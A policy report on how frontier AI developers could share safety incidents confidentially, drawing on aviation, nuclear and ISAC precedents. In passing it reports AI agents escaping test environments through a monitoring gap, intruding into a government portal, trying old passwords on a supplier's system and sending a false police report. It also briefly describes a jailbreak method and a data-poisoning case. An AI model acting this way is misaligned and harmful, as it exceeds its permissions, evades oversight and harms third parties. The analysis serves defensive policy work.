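US nuclear companies went further than airlines by inspecting each other's plants. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes staff from other companies' plants to examine how a plant operates. INPO then grades the plant and reveals the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

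The average US reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980 and less than once a year by around 2000. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but the federal regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies make more money when their reactors keep running.

Peer pressure sometimes worked only after the regulator acted. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. The regulator closed the plant in 1987 after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and senior executives left. INPO's inspectors could also miss serious problems. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid by the time workers found the hole in 2002.

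The political scientist Joseph Rees called nuclear operators "hostages of each other", because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against them all. Operators also had little to gain from each other's failures, because most American power companies in the 1980s had a regional monopoly. A company in Ohio did not win customers when a reactor in Pennsylvania closed. This is close to Gordon and colleagues' assumption that neither firm profits from the other's losses.

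### What AI developers could copy

AI developers have only some of the features that helped airlines and nuclear companies.

| Feature | Aviation | Nuclear power | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for whoever reports | The FAA waives many penalties | Inspection results stay private | A private agreement, with details unpublished |
| Outside check on repairs | FAA inspectors | INPO teams and the regulator | Limited, and mostly at the developer's invitation |
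| Financial pressure to improve | Passengers avoid unsafe airlines | Insurance premiums partly depend on grades | No equivalent insurer |
| Common measure of safety | Deaths and accidents per flight | Unplanned shutdowns, among others | None |
| Effect of one firm's failure on the others | Damages trust in flying, but passengers can switch | Threatens the whole industry | Invites regulation of all, but customers can switch |

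Having only a few members is partly an advantage, because six companies can meet every week and each will notice if another never contributes. In CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing service, by contrast, more than 240 participants could contribute nothing in the same year without any consequences. But six companies have fewer incidents to compare than the airline industry does, and losing one active contributor could leave the exchange with nothing to share, as nearly happened to CISA's service in 2022.

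Old lessons are less valuable in AI because models change quickly. An airliner can stay in service for decades, so a warning about its instruments stays useful for years. A developer may replace a model within months, and the new one may behave quite differently, as Anthropic found when it tried newer models in a simulation of one of its incidents. An exchange should therefore focus on tests that members can rerun on each new model, and on weaknesses in the systems around models, such as a test environment that lets agents reach the internet. Those systems probably change more slowly than the models.

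Unplanned reactor shutdowns were a useful measure because every company counted them the same way and most people agreed that fewer was better. AI developers could start with a similarly narrow measure, such as how often an agent exceeds its permissions in a standard set of tests. It would be imperfect, because a company could train its models to pass the tests without making them safer elsewhere, so members would have to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly. But without any common measure, members would not know whether they had become safer, even if the exchange passed on thousands of warnings.

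Peer inspection would be the most useful practice to copy and the hardest to arrange. In the nuclear industry, an outsider could check whether a company had acted on a warning. Neither the Frontier Model Forum's published description nor CISA's service provides for such checks. A nuclear operator could let a colleague from another company walk through its control room without losing customers, but OpenAI would be much less willing to let Google's engineers examine how it trains its models. Independent inspectors could do this work if all the companies accepted them. The companies could then see each other's inspection results but not each other's methods. The inspectors would still need the backing of a regulator or an insurer for cases like Peach Bottom, where a company hears the criticism but does not change.

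## Who may join, and who can vouch for them

A bank that applies to FS-ISAC can show that a financial regulator supervises it. No US agency licenses companies to train AI models, so developers there lack equivalent proof. An exchange for AI would therefore have to decide for itself which organisations qualify, which of their employees may read which reports, and who can vouch for the organisations and their employees.

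### How existing centres choose

FS-ISAC limits full membership to regulated financial firms and financial trade associations. Bank licensing already covers much of the vetting, since a supervisor has checked who runs the company and what it does. Suppliers join on separate terms. A company that sells security products to banks can use neither the library of alerts nor the members' chat service. A company that runs a bank's security for it is barred from the chat service but not the alerts. The boundary is a little unclear even in finance, because FS-ISAC's *Member Benefits* also lists utilities, back-office suppliers and financial technology firms as eligible.

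The centre for universities and research organisations relies more on personal knowledge. Under REN-ISAC's membership guide (2022), the university is the member, but the centre vets the university's staff one by one. A senior official, such as the chief information officer, nominates an employee, and people at other institutions then have at least six business days to object, though none of them has to vouch for an ordinary nominee.

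REN-ISAC's most trusted group, XSec, is harder to enter. A candidate must first spend six weeks in good standing in the group for security staff, then have two XSec members, at least one from another institution, personally vouch for them. Each must explain how they know the candidate and say explicitly that they trust them. A recommendation from a trusted friend is not enough. The candidate's university must also be able to find and repair compromised machines promptly, so XSec considers whether an institution can act on warnings as well as whether its staff can keep secrets.

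REN-ISAC concedes that vouching works badly for institutions whose staff nobody knows. A new AI company's engineers, by contrast, may well have worked for the incumbents, so the people who know them best would be former colleagues who now compete with them.

### No licence and a moving threshold

The obvious substitute for a licence is a test of what a company's models can do, but a company's result can change as other companies' models improve. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, define frontier systems as those that match the most capable models at the time. A developer could therefore drop out of the category just because a competitor released a more capable model.

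Their own proposal for an AI-ISAC avoids this problem by naming the members, which are five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), four data centre operators, and four US security and intelligence bodies. The list makes membership clear, but someone would have to revise it whenever another developer caught up. It also leaves out Hugging Face and the companies that test models.

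The US government has a more flexible test. Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decide what counts as a "covered frontier model" based on the classified hacking tests that the order called for. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.

The tests should be kept secret because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them. But if the threshold is secret too, a company can't tell whether its model is above or below it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests publishing the threshold and classifying only the tests. Export controls have worked this way for decades, with public limits on encryption key length and computer performance. The government finished its framework in August but had not released it by September,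 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unknown which models the framework covers and who is allowed to read it.

Using the NSA's designation as the entry test would be a mistake for an exchange meant to cover more than hacking, because it would exclude a developer whose model was unusually good at designing biological viruses but mediocre at breaking into computers.

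### Which employees read which reports

When a competitor reports how its safeguards failed, a developer with thousands of employees can't let all of them read the report. REN-ISAC shares information with vetted individuals rather than with their universities, so an analyst who receives it may not be free to forward it to a manager.

Gekker and colleagues want AI companies to adapt the checks that governments use for security clearances. Ordinary employers look at criminal records and past jobs, while a clearance investigation also covers debts, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. The aim is to find people whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe, blackmail or recruit. The threat is real. A court has convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Companies would repeat the checks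 periodically, and each employee would see only the information their work required.

Requiring full clearances would also let the government decide which individual engineers could take part. Clearances are normally open only to US citizens, which would rule out many of the people who understand the models best. Gekker and colleagues offer a milder alternative, in which investigators would run checks, such as for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a formal clearance. They also warn that excessive vetting can slow research and drive away talented staff.

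Limiting the number of people who can read a report may prevent more leaks than vetting them. Suppose each reader has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the report in a year, independently of the others. If six companies each give 50 people access, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. Vetting that halved each person's risk would reduce this to about 14%. Giving access to only ten people at each company would reduce it to about 6% without any vetting. The real probabilities are unknown. Limiting access is also faster, since a company can cut its list of readers in an afternoon, while a background investigation can take months.

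### Who should decide

Existing members, a government agency or an independent certifier could control admission. Each would know different things about an applicant and have different reasons to be unfair.

| Gatekeeper | What it knows | Conflict of interest | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing members | Whether an applicant has the technical skill to contribute | They would be judging competitors | The exchange's board, which the members may control |
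| Government agency | Links to foreign states and criminal groups | It may want to reward or punish a company for other reasons | Courts and legislators, if the criteria are public |
| Accredited third party | Whether an applicant's security and staff checks work | Applicants pay its fees | The body that accredited it |

Executive Order 14409 combines two of these gatekeepers, since developers and officials are to choose together the "trusted partners" that get early access to a covered model. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the order gives no criteria for this choice. On the day President Trump signed it, Anthropic announced it was widening access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200. An organisation left off such a list has to wait while others repair their systems.

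Joint selection would be useful if the developer judged technical skill and the government checked for hostile connections. But a developer could favour its best customers, and officials could favour their allies. A rejected company would not know whether the developer or the government had turned it down.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported this warning alongside a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. The department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. An exchange that required members to be in good standing with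 the department might have had to expel Anthropic, one of its most knowledgeable members.

A third party that checks applicants against published criteria looks like the best of the three, provided it can ask the other two for evidence. Members could report that an applicant had broken a confidence, and an agency could report a link to a foreign service, but neither would have a veto. But few third parties in AI are qualified to do this yet.

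### Who accredits the auditors

The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed in September calls for outside auditors or evaluators but does not require accreditation or say who qualifies, what makes them independent or how they should handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its safety controls to judge whether they work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules would probably bring it business, but the accord does leave these questions open.

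Desai proposes that assessors meet minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial relationships, publish their methods and have their work independently reviewed. These requirements would also suit whoever certifies an exchange's members. Desai notes that few people understand both how models behave and how to audit a company's controls, so a credible assessment would usually need both kinds of expert.

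The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would create a system for certifying auditors and audit firms, which would give the developers behind it a say in who is fit to audit them. Its possible scientific advisers could also have conflicts of interest. According to 李, the candidates include Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Their expertise makes both obvious choices, but METR evaluates frontier models and might need the authority's accreditation, and OpenAI is one of the authority's sponsors. There are so few experts that the authority would struggle to find advisers without such ties, so it would have to disclose the ties and keep advisers out of decisions about their own organisations.

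Governments may take over some of this work. A draft federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has a subtitle on independent verification. Until a law like it passes, the credibility of an auditor's credential will depend only on the issuer's reputation.

### Who certifies the centre

Members also need a reason to trust the exchange itself. The private AI-ISAC, launched in October 2025, has its headquarters at the International Association of Certified ISAOs, in an education building at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. In its launch announcement, AI-ISAC calls itself a "globally trusted platform" but doesn't name any members, whether frontier developers or others.

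Nothing in the announcement suggests bad faith. The centre is new, and both speakers at its first webinar had worked for the Department of Homeland Security. But an engineer looking for a place to report a dangerous jailbreak could easily assume that the AI-ISAC belonged to the government. Any group can use the name, so the engineer cannot rely on it. Nor can they rely on the word "certified" in the host's name without knowing who did the certifying and what was checked.

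Before sending a report to any centre, a developer could ask who owns and funds it, which companies belong, who reads submissions, whether anyone has vetted those readers, and whether an outsider has tested its security by trying to break in. FS-ISAC's published rules address several of these questions by requiring background checks on staff, security monitoring, visitor logs and a plan for responding to a breach. An independent certifier could verify the answers for an AI centre and publish the result, so that applicants wouldn't each have to repeat the work.

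### Five applicants

An information-sharing body can ask the same four questions about very different applicants. What could the applicant report that others don't know? What could it fix after a warning? Could it keep the warning secret? Would it gain by misusing the warning?

| Applicant | What it could report | What it could fix | Main risk | Suitable access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New US frontier developer | Attacks on its models and failures in its tests | Its own models | It competes with every member | Full membership after a trial period |
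| Chinese open-weight developer | Poisoned training data, jailbreaks | Its next model, but not copies already downloaded | Its government may be entitled to the report | Alerts, and a way to send reports |
| Start-up that builds agents on others' models | How agents misbehave at real businesses | Permissions, monitoring and tools | Weak security, and a large staff turnover | Detailed reports on agents only |
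| University group | New jailbreaks and research methods | Very little directly | Pressure to publish | A sponsored place on a specific project |
| Independent evaluator | Failures at several developers | Its own tests | Its clients, or its duty to inform the public | A sponsored place without a vote |

The new American developer is the easiest applicant to justify admitting, because it sees the same attacks as the members and can retrain its models. It might receive ordinary reports at first, then the most sensitive ones after a few months if it had sent something useful and leaked nothing. REN-ISAC's six-week wait is a precedent, though an exchange with few incidents would need longer to judge a newcomer. The Frontier Model Forum already plans to try sharing with such companies, so this applicant may not have to wait for a new institution.

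The Chinese developer is a much harder case, because excluding it harms everyone else. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted malicious text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek's R1 model learned from it how to bypass its own safeguards, according to Banerjee and Aarne. American companies also train on public code, so a quick warning from DeepSeek could have helped them check their own data. American defenders also depend on Chinese models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, made by a developer in Beijing, to investigate its breach in July.

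Microsoft's experience shows the risk of admitting members to a sharing programme. It gives security companies around the world early details of flaws in its products so that they can prepare protections. In 2025 it investigated whether a leak from this programme had led to a wave of attacks on its SharePoint software. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reported that Microsoft then restricted access for companies in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to their governments. An honest employee at a Chinese AI developer could face the same legal duty, even if someone vouched for them.

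Microsoft's rule is better than a ban on a nationality because it is based on the actual danger and would apply equally to any other country with such a law. But it would not settle the matter for the Forum, whose members could hardly reveal how they detect copying of their models to the Chinese developers they accuse of it.

The start-up might have made the freight company's invoice agent, which tried old passwords on a supplier's warehouse system. The start-up could tell the exchange what the agent did and which safeguards stopped it, which the model's developer might never learn otherwise. It can't retrain the model, so it doesn't need a working jailbreak for a biology question. Access to particular subjects would suit it better than a lower grade of access to everything.

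REN-ISAC already lets university research groups take part as "affiliates", usually with access to information marked GREEN. Its guide gives the example of a professor and a graduate student who study security data. The student can be an affiliate but does not qualify as an ordinary representative. An AI exchange could use the same arrangement for a project on jailbreaks and agree in advance how long the researchers must wait before publishing.

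REN-ISAC's rules for admitting outside experts would almost suit evaluators. An XSec member must sponsor the expert, and two-thirds of a panel of the membership committee and two directors must approve the nomination before the wider membership considers it. The expert pays no fee, has no vote and faces a review every year. But REN-ISAC says that someone whose job is to report incidents publicly would probably be ineligible. An AI exchange that copied this rule could exclude METR, which helped to produce the fullest outside account of the Hugging Face breach.

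A narrower rule would let evaluators publish what they discovered through their own work while keeping other members' reports confidential. FS-ISAC's definition of confidential information already exempts anything a recipient develops independently. An evaluator would need dated records to prove that it made a finding independently, and some developers would still worry that a confidential report had led the evaluator to the finding.

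### A barrier to competitors, or protection against leaks

A company outside the exchange has to run expensive tests to discover what its competitors learn from each other for free. If customers, insurers or government buyers also come to treat membership as a sign of safety, a rejected developer could lose contracts. Existing members would then have a commercial reason to reject competitors, even if they cited trust as the reason.

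Smaller developers already suspect that Washington's rules favour the largest ones. On 4 August the White House discussed its framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. Some large companies also dislike the idea of a common gatekeeper. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

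Incumbents reply that a single leak could end all sharing. A bank that learns of a leaked web address can block it, but a developer whose unrepaired jailbreak leaks may need weeks to retrain its model, and would probably never send such a report again. The other members would notice, and an exchange with six contributors could not survive many of them deciding to stop reporting.

This is a strong reason to restrict access to a working jailbreak, but a weak reason not to tell a smaller developer that agents have been escaping from a common type of test environment. The sensitivity of a report should determine who receives it, and most lessons about safeguards are not very sensitive. Keeping the membership criteria secret is even harder to defend, because publishing them would leak nothing. An exchange that was sincere about security could state its requirements, give rejected applicants written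 reasons, and let someone who doesn't work for a competitor hear appeals. Competition law may also limit how far rivals can exclude each other.

### Tiers and one-way alerts

A centre can warn an organisation without trusting it with all its information, as FS-ISAC does with its critical notices for small American banks. Microsoft made a similar compromise after its suspected leak. The affected companies still receive a general written description of each flaw, but no longer get code that demonstrates how to exploit it (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*).

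The distinction between a description and a working attack is less clear for AI than for other software. An expert may need days to turn a paragraph about a software flaw into a program that exploits it. But someone could almost use the earlier jailbreak, in which a user scatters a dangerous question through a long programming task, from the description alone. A sender who kept the alert vague enough to be safe might say only that long programming tasks can defeat a filter, and the recipient would have to find the rest by experiment.

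The centre could itself run the secret prompts on the recipient's model and send back the failure rate, perhaps with a note that the output filter missed most of the dangerous answers. The developer would then know that it had a problem and roughly where, and could ask for another test after fixing it. With an open-weight model, the centre would not need the developer's cooperation, because anyone can download the model. A Chinese developer could therefore get a useful warning without seeing any of the prompts. The centre would need computing power and skilled staff. It would also have to limit the number of tests, because a developer that asked for hundreds could gradually work out what was in them.

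One-way alerts also create free riders, because recipients do not have to share anything. This matters little for a small company with nothing to report, but a capable developer might prefer to keep receiving alerts without ever risking a disclosure of its own. The exchange could offer such a developer fuller access in return for contributions, and still send it urgent warnings if it contributes nothing.

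### Withdrawing a credential

Most withdrawals of access are routine. When an employee with access to FS-ISAC's systems leaves, the employer's main contact must report the departure immediately. REN-ISAC requires a university to notify it if the university suspends someone or begins to doubt their trustworthiness, and it staffs a telephone line day and night for urgent changes. An AI exchange would need to be at least as quick, because an engineer who leaves one developer may start work at a competitor. The new employer could nominate the engineer again, but the engineer should not keep the old credential.

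Misconduct is harder to handle. A REN-ISAC member can privately challenge another member's fitness, and the centre may expel a person or an institution without notice. FS-ISAC's board can expel a firm for breaking its competition rules and keep the rest of that year's fee. These powers work in a large centre, where losing one member changes little. In an exchange of six, the other five would be judging a competitor, and expelling it would remove a large share of the information.

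A member can also lose its place for reasons unrelated to its conduct. In 2019 FIRST, a global association of teams that respond to computer security incidents, suspended the Chinese company Huawei on legal advice after US export rules changed. Fierce Network reported that FIRST's director, Chris Gibson, wanted to limit the effect of such rules on incident responders and thought companies like Huawei should be able to take part. A US-based AI exchange could face a similar restriction on a foreign member, so it should decide beforehand which warnings it could lawfully continue to send.

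An exchange could withdraw a member's credential in stages, which would be less drastic than doing it all at once. If it suspected a leak, it could stop sending the member RED reports that day, keep sending urgent alerts, and give an independent reviewer a fixed period to investigate. Credentials could also expire every year, so that the exchange could decline to renew one without proving an offence. The same should apply to auditors, though withdrawing an auditor's credential would also mean rechecking the companies it had approved.

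FS-ISAC and REN-ISAC keep their confidentiality rules in force after membership ends, but a former member still knows what it has read. A developer that has already trained its model on a competitor's report, for example, can't easily undo the training.

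## What stays confidential, and from whom

A developer may hesitate to write down everything it knows about a failure, even if it trusts the other members of an exchange. A competitor could copy a method from the report, a regulator could base a fine on it, a journalist could quote it, and a criminal could use it. A safeguard against one of these readers may not work against the others. Removing the company's name, for example, makes an embarrassing headline less likely but doesn't make a working jailbreak any less useful to a criminal.

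### Four unwelcome readers

Suppose a developer discovers that its agents got out of a test environment, without harming anyone, because a monitoring program ignored one type of network connection.

A full report could show rivals how the developer trains its agents and how much computing power it gives them, so the developer has a good reason to leave those details out. But other developers need enough detail about the test environment to tell whether theirs has the same fault, and a report that mentions only "a monitoring gap" doesn't provide it.

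A regulator might treat a developer's report of a near miss as evidence that the developer knew its monitoring was weak. If developers withhold near misses for that reason, officials can't notice when several companies have the same fault, and may write rules for the wrong problem.

The developer may also worry that the public will misread an early account that later proves wrong, or that customers will leave. Meanwhile, those customers are deciding how far to trust its agents without knowing about the escape.

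Keeping a weakness secret from attackers is easiest to justify before it is fixed. But the secrecy also leaves organisations outside the exchange exposed if they use the same monitoring program and don't know they need to fix it. Companies can also cite the risk of attack when they mainly want to avoid embarrassment. US electricity companies opposed a 2019 proposal to name those that had broken cybersecurity rules, arguing that the names would help people attack them. An advocate replied, in a letter on the website of the campaign Secure the Grid (2019), that attackers could already find targets in a public list of all the regulated companies. The reply is only partly convincing, since a list of companies with weak security is more useful to an attacker than a list of every company. But that danger mostly passes once a company has fixed the weakness, even though being named would still embarrass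 it.

### Anonymity among six companies

If an unsigned report leaks from the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, an outsider has a one-in-six chance of guessing which member wrote it. Another member can rule itself out, which leaves five candidates.

Suppose an unsigned report to FS-ISAC's 5,000 members contains a detail that is true of one member in ten, such as the use of a particular payroll supplier. About 500 members could have sent it. A second, unrelated detail that is equally common reduces that number to about 50, and a third reduces it to five. A bank that has revealed three such details is therefore about as exposed as an AI developer that has revealed none.

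One more detail can easily identify the developer in an anonymous report. If only one of the six trains its agents in a certain way, mentioning the method reveals which one it is. Engineers also move between these companies and may recognise a former employer's vocabulary. A wrong guess also does harm, because an innocent member gets the blame and can clear itself only by persuading people to suspect another member.

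Members of a small exchange should probably assume that the others will work out who wrote each report. They would then rely on limits on how recipients may use it, such as the Forum's list of permitted uses. Removing names is still worthwhile in case a report leaks to people who know less about the companies.

### What the usual protections can do

*Aggregation* combines many companies' reports into totals. The electricity industry's centre, the E-ISAC, does this with physical security incidents such as theft and vandalism. Under its *Information Sharing Guide* (2026), members send spreadsheets weekly or monthly and receive benchmarks and an analysis of trends. Totals hide less in a small group. If six developers together record 40 escapes in a month and one of them had 5, that developer knows the other five had 35. If the total was only 12 the month before, when one company sent no figures,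 everyone will suspect that the increase came from that company. Officials and the public could still use totals to see whether escapes are becoming more common, but engineers can't use them to fix anything.

The developers would not even have to trust the exchange with their individual figures. A company with 7 escapes could split that number into six random numbers that add up to 7, keep one and send one to each of the other five companies. If every company did the same, added up the pieces it held and announced the result, the six results would sum to the group's total without anyone seeing another company's figure. This can't stop a company from entering a false number, and members could still draw conclusions from the total.

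Another cryptographic technique, private set intersection, finds the entries that two lists have in common without revealing the rest. After the July breach, Hugging Face could have used it to compare the servers in its attack records with AI developers' lists of their own servers. A match might have identified OpenAI sooner, and neither company would have had to hand over its full list. The method works for exact items such as server addresses, but it is much less useful for accounts of a model's misbehaviour, because two companies would describe the same behaviour in different words.

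*Delayed release* gives members time to fix a fault before attackers learn of it, and a training method may be less commercially sensitive after six months. But a six-month delay on OpenAI's late-May escape would have held back the warning until late November, long after the Hugging Face breach. An exchange could send the technical warning immediately and publish the circumstances later.

A neutral intermediary can see information that rivals would not show each other. The evaluator METR tried this role with several developers in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had to approve any non-public information about them that METR wanted to include, but they had no right to approve the industry-wide report as a whole. Until they gave that approval, they could also leave the project without any announcement, so readers could not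 tell whether a company with bad results had dropped out. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. An exchange could avoid the problem of unannounced exits by publishing its list of participants at the start.

*Access controls* let an exchange give different readers different versions of a report. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) describes how Anthropic's 2024 safety policy did this with assessments of its models' dangerous capabilities. Ordinary staff would receive a summary without the most sensitive details, and a smaller group would receive a nearly complete version. Anthropic would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection, and would publish the main findings when it released the model. Such controls reduce the number of people who could leak a report, but anyone who has read it still knows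 what it says, and the controls don't override a legal demand for the document.

### The wall inside the E-ISAC

For more than 25 years, the electricity industry has been a test of whether companies will share confidential information with a centre that belongs to their enforcer. The E-ISAC, founded in 1999, is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which enforces reliability and security standards for the power grid and can impose fines of more than a million dollars. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees NERC.

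NERC separates the two jobs with rules and physical barriers. Its code of conduct forbids E-ISAC staff to pass on information about possible violations and forbids compliance staff to seek it from them, according to Utility Dive. The two groups use separate computer networks and work behind locked doors. Security consultant Tom Alrich told Utility Dive that NERC built a wall through its Washington office. Members may post reports without their names, and the E-ISAC removes identifying details before sharing a report more widely unless the member agrees to leave them in.

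In 2023 NERC said the arrangement had "worked effectively and without fail". Its critics do not seem to have cited a case in which a confidential report reached the enforcement staff. Many companies were still wary. Company lawyers sometimes advised against sharing information with the E-ISAC because of the legal risk, according to *Revising Public-Private Collaboration to Protect U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2023) by CSC 2.0, a group that continues the work of a congressional commission on cybersecurity.

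The E-ISAC had been trying to calm this fear for years. In 2018 it invited security staff from public power companies to its offices to see the separation for themselves, as Sobczak reported in *Grid monitor gambles on more utility information-sharing* (2018). Michael Fish of the Salt River Project, a large Arizona utility, said he had no trust issues and thought others would be more comfortable once they understood the arrangement. But the consultant Patrick Miller told Sobczak that "what's volunteered is very little". Lawyers may be harder to persuade than engineers, because a lawyer who advises against sharing information isn't blamed when another utility misses a warning as a result.

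It is hard to measure how much the companies hold back. An article on Energy Central contrasted the eight cyber incidents reported to the centre in 2022 with 35 cases, recorded on Energy Department forms, in which staffed control centres completely lost monitoring or control for at least half an hour. The article accused NERC of using a definition that left out many real incidents. But equipment failures and faulty updates can also blind a control centre, so the difference does not show that companies concealed 27 attacks. The amount of information the centre sends out does not settle the question either. E&E News' *Grid’s ‘town crier’ separates cyber signal from noise* reported that the E-ISAC had doubled its output in a year, but it could have done so without hearing more from utilities.

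Moving the E-ISAC out of NERC would remove the main cause of suspicion. Miller suggested an independent host, modelled on NASA's role in aviation. CSC 2.0 found no obvious solution, because the E-ISAC would probably lose important funding and relationships if it left.

If many utilities report the same weakness, the centre should be able to tell NERC without naming them, so that NERC can write a better standard. The federal regulator asked what information NERC received from the centre and whether NERC used it to improve standards, and NERC filed a further explanation in June 2020. An AI exchange could publish each summary it gives to the people who write rules, so that members could see that it had passed on nothing else.

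Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could avoid much of this trouble by keeping their planned Standards Authority out of the Forum's exchange. The Forum has its own staff and income, so unlike the E-ISAC, it would not lose its funding by being separate from the enforcer.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The E-ISAC's wall applies to NERC's own staff, but it would not stop an outside agency from demanding documents. One such agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating leading AI companies over the dangers of their technology.

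On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not identify them, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

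The claim that METR has received a demand from the FTC appears to be unconfirmed. A senior FTC official told Reuters that the investigation covers METR, which both companies had used to examine incidents. The agency had yet to send its demands when *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported the news. Curi's source said in October that demands to third-party organisations would follow later. Infobae's summary of the inquiry on 4 November, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), mentioned no demand to METR. METR may have received one since then without publicity.

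The FTC could probably demand records from an information-sharing body too. Federal law lets it send a civil investigative demand to anyone it has reason to believe holds relevant documents, and the Forum's non-profit status would not protect its files. A promise of confidentiality among members or a RED label under the Traffic Light Protocol does not override such a demand, though the recipient can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw it. The 2015 Act gives some protection to cyber threat indicators, but an account of a model's misbehaviour may contain few of them.

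The agency could also get the same material from a member. In a 2024 study of AI partnerships, the FTC ordered companies to produce information they had given to other government bodies, including foreign ones, in related inquiries. In an inquiry into personalised pricing this October, it defined "document" to include chats, shared workspaces and material in AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026). If the FTC used the same definition in an inquiry into safety incidents, an engineer who pasted a competitor's report into a chatbot for a summary would create another document the agency could request.

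Exemptions from public-records laws do not solve this problem. Freedom of information law covers federal agencies, so a journalist can't use it to obtain files that only a private exchange holds. If the exchange sends a copy to an agency, the journalist can ask for that copy, and the agency needs an exemption to refuse. The Department of Homeland Security promises utilities such an exemption, as California and New York do for AI incident reports. These exemptions do not necessarily stop another agency or a court from obtaining a report, and they do not bind foreign governments. Australia's government, for example, released its correspondence about the Medicare intrusion to parliament.

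The FTC can investigate a developer and request its internal logs even if the developer stays out of an exchange. Sharing adds the engineers' candid opinions to the evidence. A sentence such as "we should have caught this in May" would help a government lawyer at least as much as it would help other developers improve their monitoring.

### Disclosure that never reaches the victim

Critics of confidential exchanges worry that a company could tell only its competitors about an incident and then announce that it had disclosed the incident responsibly. If OpenAI had told the Frontier Model Forum's members about the Australian intrusion as soon as it recorded the case in August, it could truthfully have said that it shared the case promptly, even though Services Australia would have known nothing for another month. The Forum's brief on information sharing sets no rule on when a developer should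 tell victims.

A more recent case raises the same concern. According to Infobae, Anthropic disclosed in October that one of its models had sent a false report of a homicide to Philadelphia's police in July. A confidential warning might have led other developers to check what their agents were sending to the authorities, but the police would not have learned from it that the report was false.

Defenders of confidentiality reply that companies will stop looking for problems if finding them puts the company at risk. Bill Lawrence, who then ran the E-ISAC, warned in 2018 that forcing utilities to report certain discoveries could make them less inclined to search for them. This is a serious concern in AI, where an incident may sit unnoticed in old logs. Anthropic found its first three intrusions only by searching its own test records, which nobody outside the company could have done. But the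 argument is much stronger for an escape that reached nobody else's system than for an intrusion whose victim may still have a vulnerability to fix.

A compromise would protect the analysis that a company prepares for the exchange, but not the underlying facts or the company's duty to warn victims. American hospitals already have a rule of this kind. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects analyses that hospitals send to specialised safety organisations, but a patient's medical record does not become secret because a hospital sends a copy along with them. For AI, the rule might work as follows:

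| Case | What could stay in the exchange | What would not be protected |
|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes from a test but enters nobody's system | The engineers' explanation of why monitoring failed | The logs, if an authority with legal power asks for them |
| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | Discussion of why it happened and why OpenAI took weeks to find it | The date, the method of entry and the files taken, which Services Australia should receive at once |
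| A freight company's agent tries old passwords on a supplier's system | Advice on which permissions to change | The attempt and the passwords used, which the supplier should receive at once |

The compromise handles these cases fairly well. In the Australian case, OpenAI could have discussed its slow detection frankly with other developers, and Services Australia could have closed its portal about a month earlier. The notice would not have needed to cover how OpenAI trains its agents.

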